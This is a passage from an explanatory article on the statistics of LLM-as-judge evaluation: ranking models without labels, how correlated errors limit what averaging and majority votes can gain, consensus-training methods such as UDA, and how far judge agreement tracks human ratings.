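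|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resampling of scores | 0.72 | 72% | 0.76 | 54% |
| Bayesian, constancy assumed | 0.82 | 85% | 0.77 | 56% |
| Bayesian, constancy relaxed | 0.81 | 85% | 0.75 | 72% |

A plain average of the judges' scores matched the true rank on GPQA only 9% of the time, presumably because it gives each model a single rank instead of a range. On Omni-MATH, relaxing constancy further raised the share of successful intervals to 90%.

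The Bayesian method mainly improves the intervals. It ranked models clearly better than the plain average on GPQA, but on MMLU-Pro the plain average had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ranking and the Bayesian versions had between 0.82 and 0.85. The Bayesian intervals still often had less than 95% coverage.

Vossler and colleagues' proof uses each judge's scores separately. Patterns of agreement between judges can add information, but only with an assumption about how the judges' errors are related. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model by estimating how sharply each judge distinguishes the AI models. The extended model's assumptions are enough to determine the ranking without labels, but the paper warns that a judge's estimated sharpness is relative to that ranking and doesn't measure correctness.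 If four judges share a bias and a fifth doesn't, the fifth can wrongly appear to be the worst judge.

### Why averaging judges stops helping

If k judges' errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of r, averaging the judges leaves

variance of average error = variance of one judge's error × [1 + (k − 1)r]/k

If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and averaging shrinks the variance to 1/k of its original size. Otherwise, the variance never falls below r times its original size, because averaging can't remove the part the errors share.

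In the example at the start, a judge-by-model interaction of 1 point left a margin of error of 2.8 points on A's 2-point lead, even with unlimited questions. Using nine judges with unrelated preferences would cut that margin to 0.9 points. If the judges' preferences had a correlation of 0.4, the margin with nine judges would be 1.9 points, and adding more judges could not bring it below about 1.8.

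The same problem affects majority votes. If three judges are each right with probability p and err independently, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that for judges who are better than chance, under a standard model of correlated votes, this falls steadily towards p as the correlation rises. For three judges who are each right 80% of the time, the model gives:

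| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.4 | 82.5% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

Yang, Hou and Yang measured these correlations in juries of repeated calls to the same judge at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

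That judge is a poor example of how correlation limits the benefit of extra votes, because it was right less than half the time. Independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.445 with three votes and 0.431 with five. The results for all the repeated-call juries are better evidence, because a formula that assumed independent votes typically missed the jury's actual accuracy by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while one that included the measured correlation missed by 0.8 and 0.4.

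### Do judges from different companies make different mistakes?

Repeated calls to one model are bound to share errors. Yang, Hou and Yang's juries of different models also did worse than independent votes would.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tasks of 1,000 items each. Three of the tasks involve simple inferences, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item in them. The fourth task was RewardBench.

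| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. But a developer without labels can't know which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice.

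Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes, k/[1 + (k − 1)r], where k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to about 2.6. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

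Some of this correlation may come from the answer key. The inference tasks treat the majority answer of 100 people as correct, even though people often disagreed. If the majority answer is questionable, judges who all give another reasonable answer are counted as making the same mistake. But RewardBench has a fixed answer key, and there the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes.

More sophisticated voting didn't solve the problem. The 1979 Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, assuming that judges err independently. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy added at most 0.2 points. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent votes on any task.

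These figures are for individual answers and don't translate directly to rankings. If nine judges misread the same difficult question, the mistake may affect every model about equally and cancel when the models are compared. Shared mistakes change the ranking only if they favour some models over others, as they did in JuStRank and in Han and Kim's study.

*CARE* (2026) tries to separate the judges' shared response to quality from their shared response to features such as length and style. Any such method needs an assumption about which hidden factor is quality. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, instead train a model to predict from the text when each judge will agree with human experts. For each answer, they use only the judges with the highest predicted reliability and give more weight to those predicted to be more reliable. They report that this agrees with people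 better than a fixed panel does, but the training requires human labels.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, train judges' ratings to agree with one another without using human labels. Ten models judged one another's answers to 500 Arena Hard prompts, making 450,000 pairwise verdicts. Each judge's verdicts produced a separate set of Elo ratings through the usual update:

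new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one verdict moves the rating. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between. The network's inputs measure how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge would give, which can reveal self-preference. Training pulls every judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges' original ratings.

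A judge's severity doesn't affect its pairwise verdicts, so the differences between the judges' original ratings reflect disagreement about particular models and about how far apart the models are.

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained network on 100 new prompts with human labels:

| Ratings | Spread between judges (Elo points) | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 194 | 0.65 |
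| UDA | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without information about the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |

The last row shows that agreement among judges can be a misleading measure of success. In this version, the judges agreed with each other slightly more than under the full method, but they agreed with people less than they did before any correction. Without the human labels, it would have looked like the best version.

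A plain average of the ten judges' original ratings had a still higher correlation, 0.89, so a developer who has already paid for all ten judges would do better to average them. UDA is more useful for improving a single judge's ratings after training. All these correlations are based on only ten models, so small differences may be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues justify the consensus target with a simplified proof that moving every judge towards the average can't increase the total size of their biases, though it may not reduce it. Suppose three judges overrate a model by 5, 3 and 1 points. Moving each halfway to their average of 3 gives 4, 3 and 2, and the total is still 9. If the biases are instead +5, −3 and +1, the average is 1 and the same step gives +3, −1 and +1, which cuts the total from 9 to 5. The total falls only when some judges overrate the model and others underrate it.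 The average bias stays the same in both cases, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

### Is agreement evidence that the judges are right?

Agreement among judges is some evidence that they are right. On Kohli's MNLI items, the majority was right 91% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63% of the time when they didn't. But if the judges had been independent, with the same accuracy, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%. Someone who treated the nine as independent would therefore be far too confident in a unanimous verdict.

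How much agreement is worth also depends on the question. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five judges score 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages that three people had also rated. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind:

| What they rated | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
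| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Whether it contained hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On language and hallucinations, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The first column alone would therefore make the judges look as good as human raters. On the first question, which has requirements that a rater can check, the judges came much closer to human agreement.

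Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether averaging more judges' ratings would match the average of two people's ratings as well as a third person's ratings did. On whether the answer did the task, averaging two judges was enough to do better than the third person. On the other two questions, averaging helped a lot, but even all five judges together did worse than the third person. For hallucinations, the correlation with the two-person average rose from about 0.29 with one judge to 0.41 with five, compared with 0.44 for the third person. They extrapolated that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach 0.43.

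They recommend running this comparison before relying on a panel's consensus. For a ranking, comparing the models' average scores makes more sense than comparing scores for individual answers.
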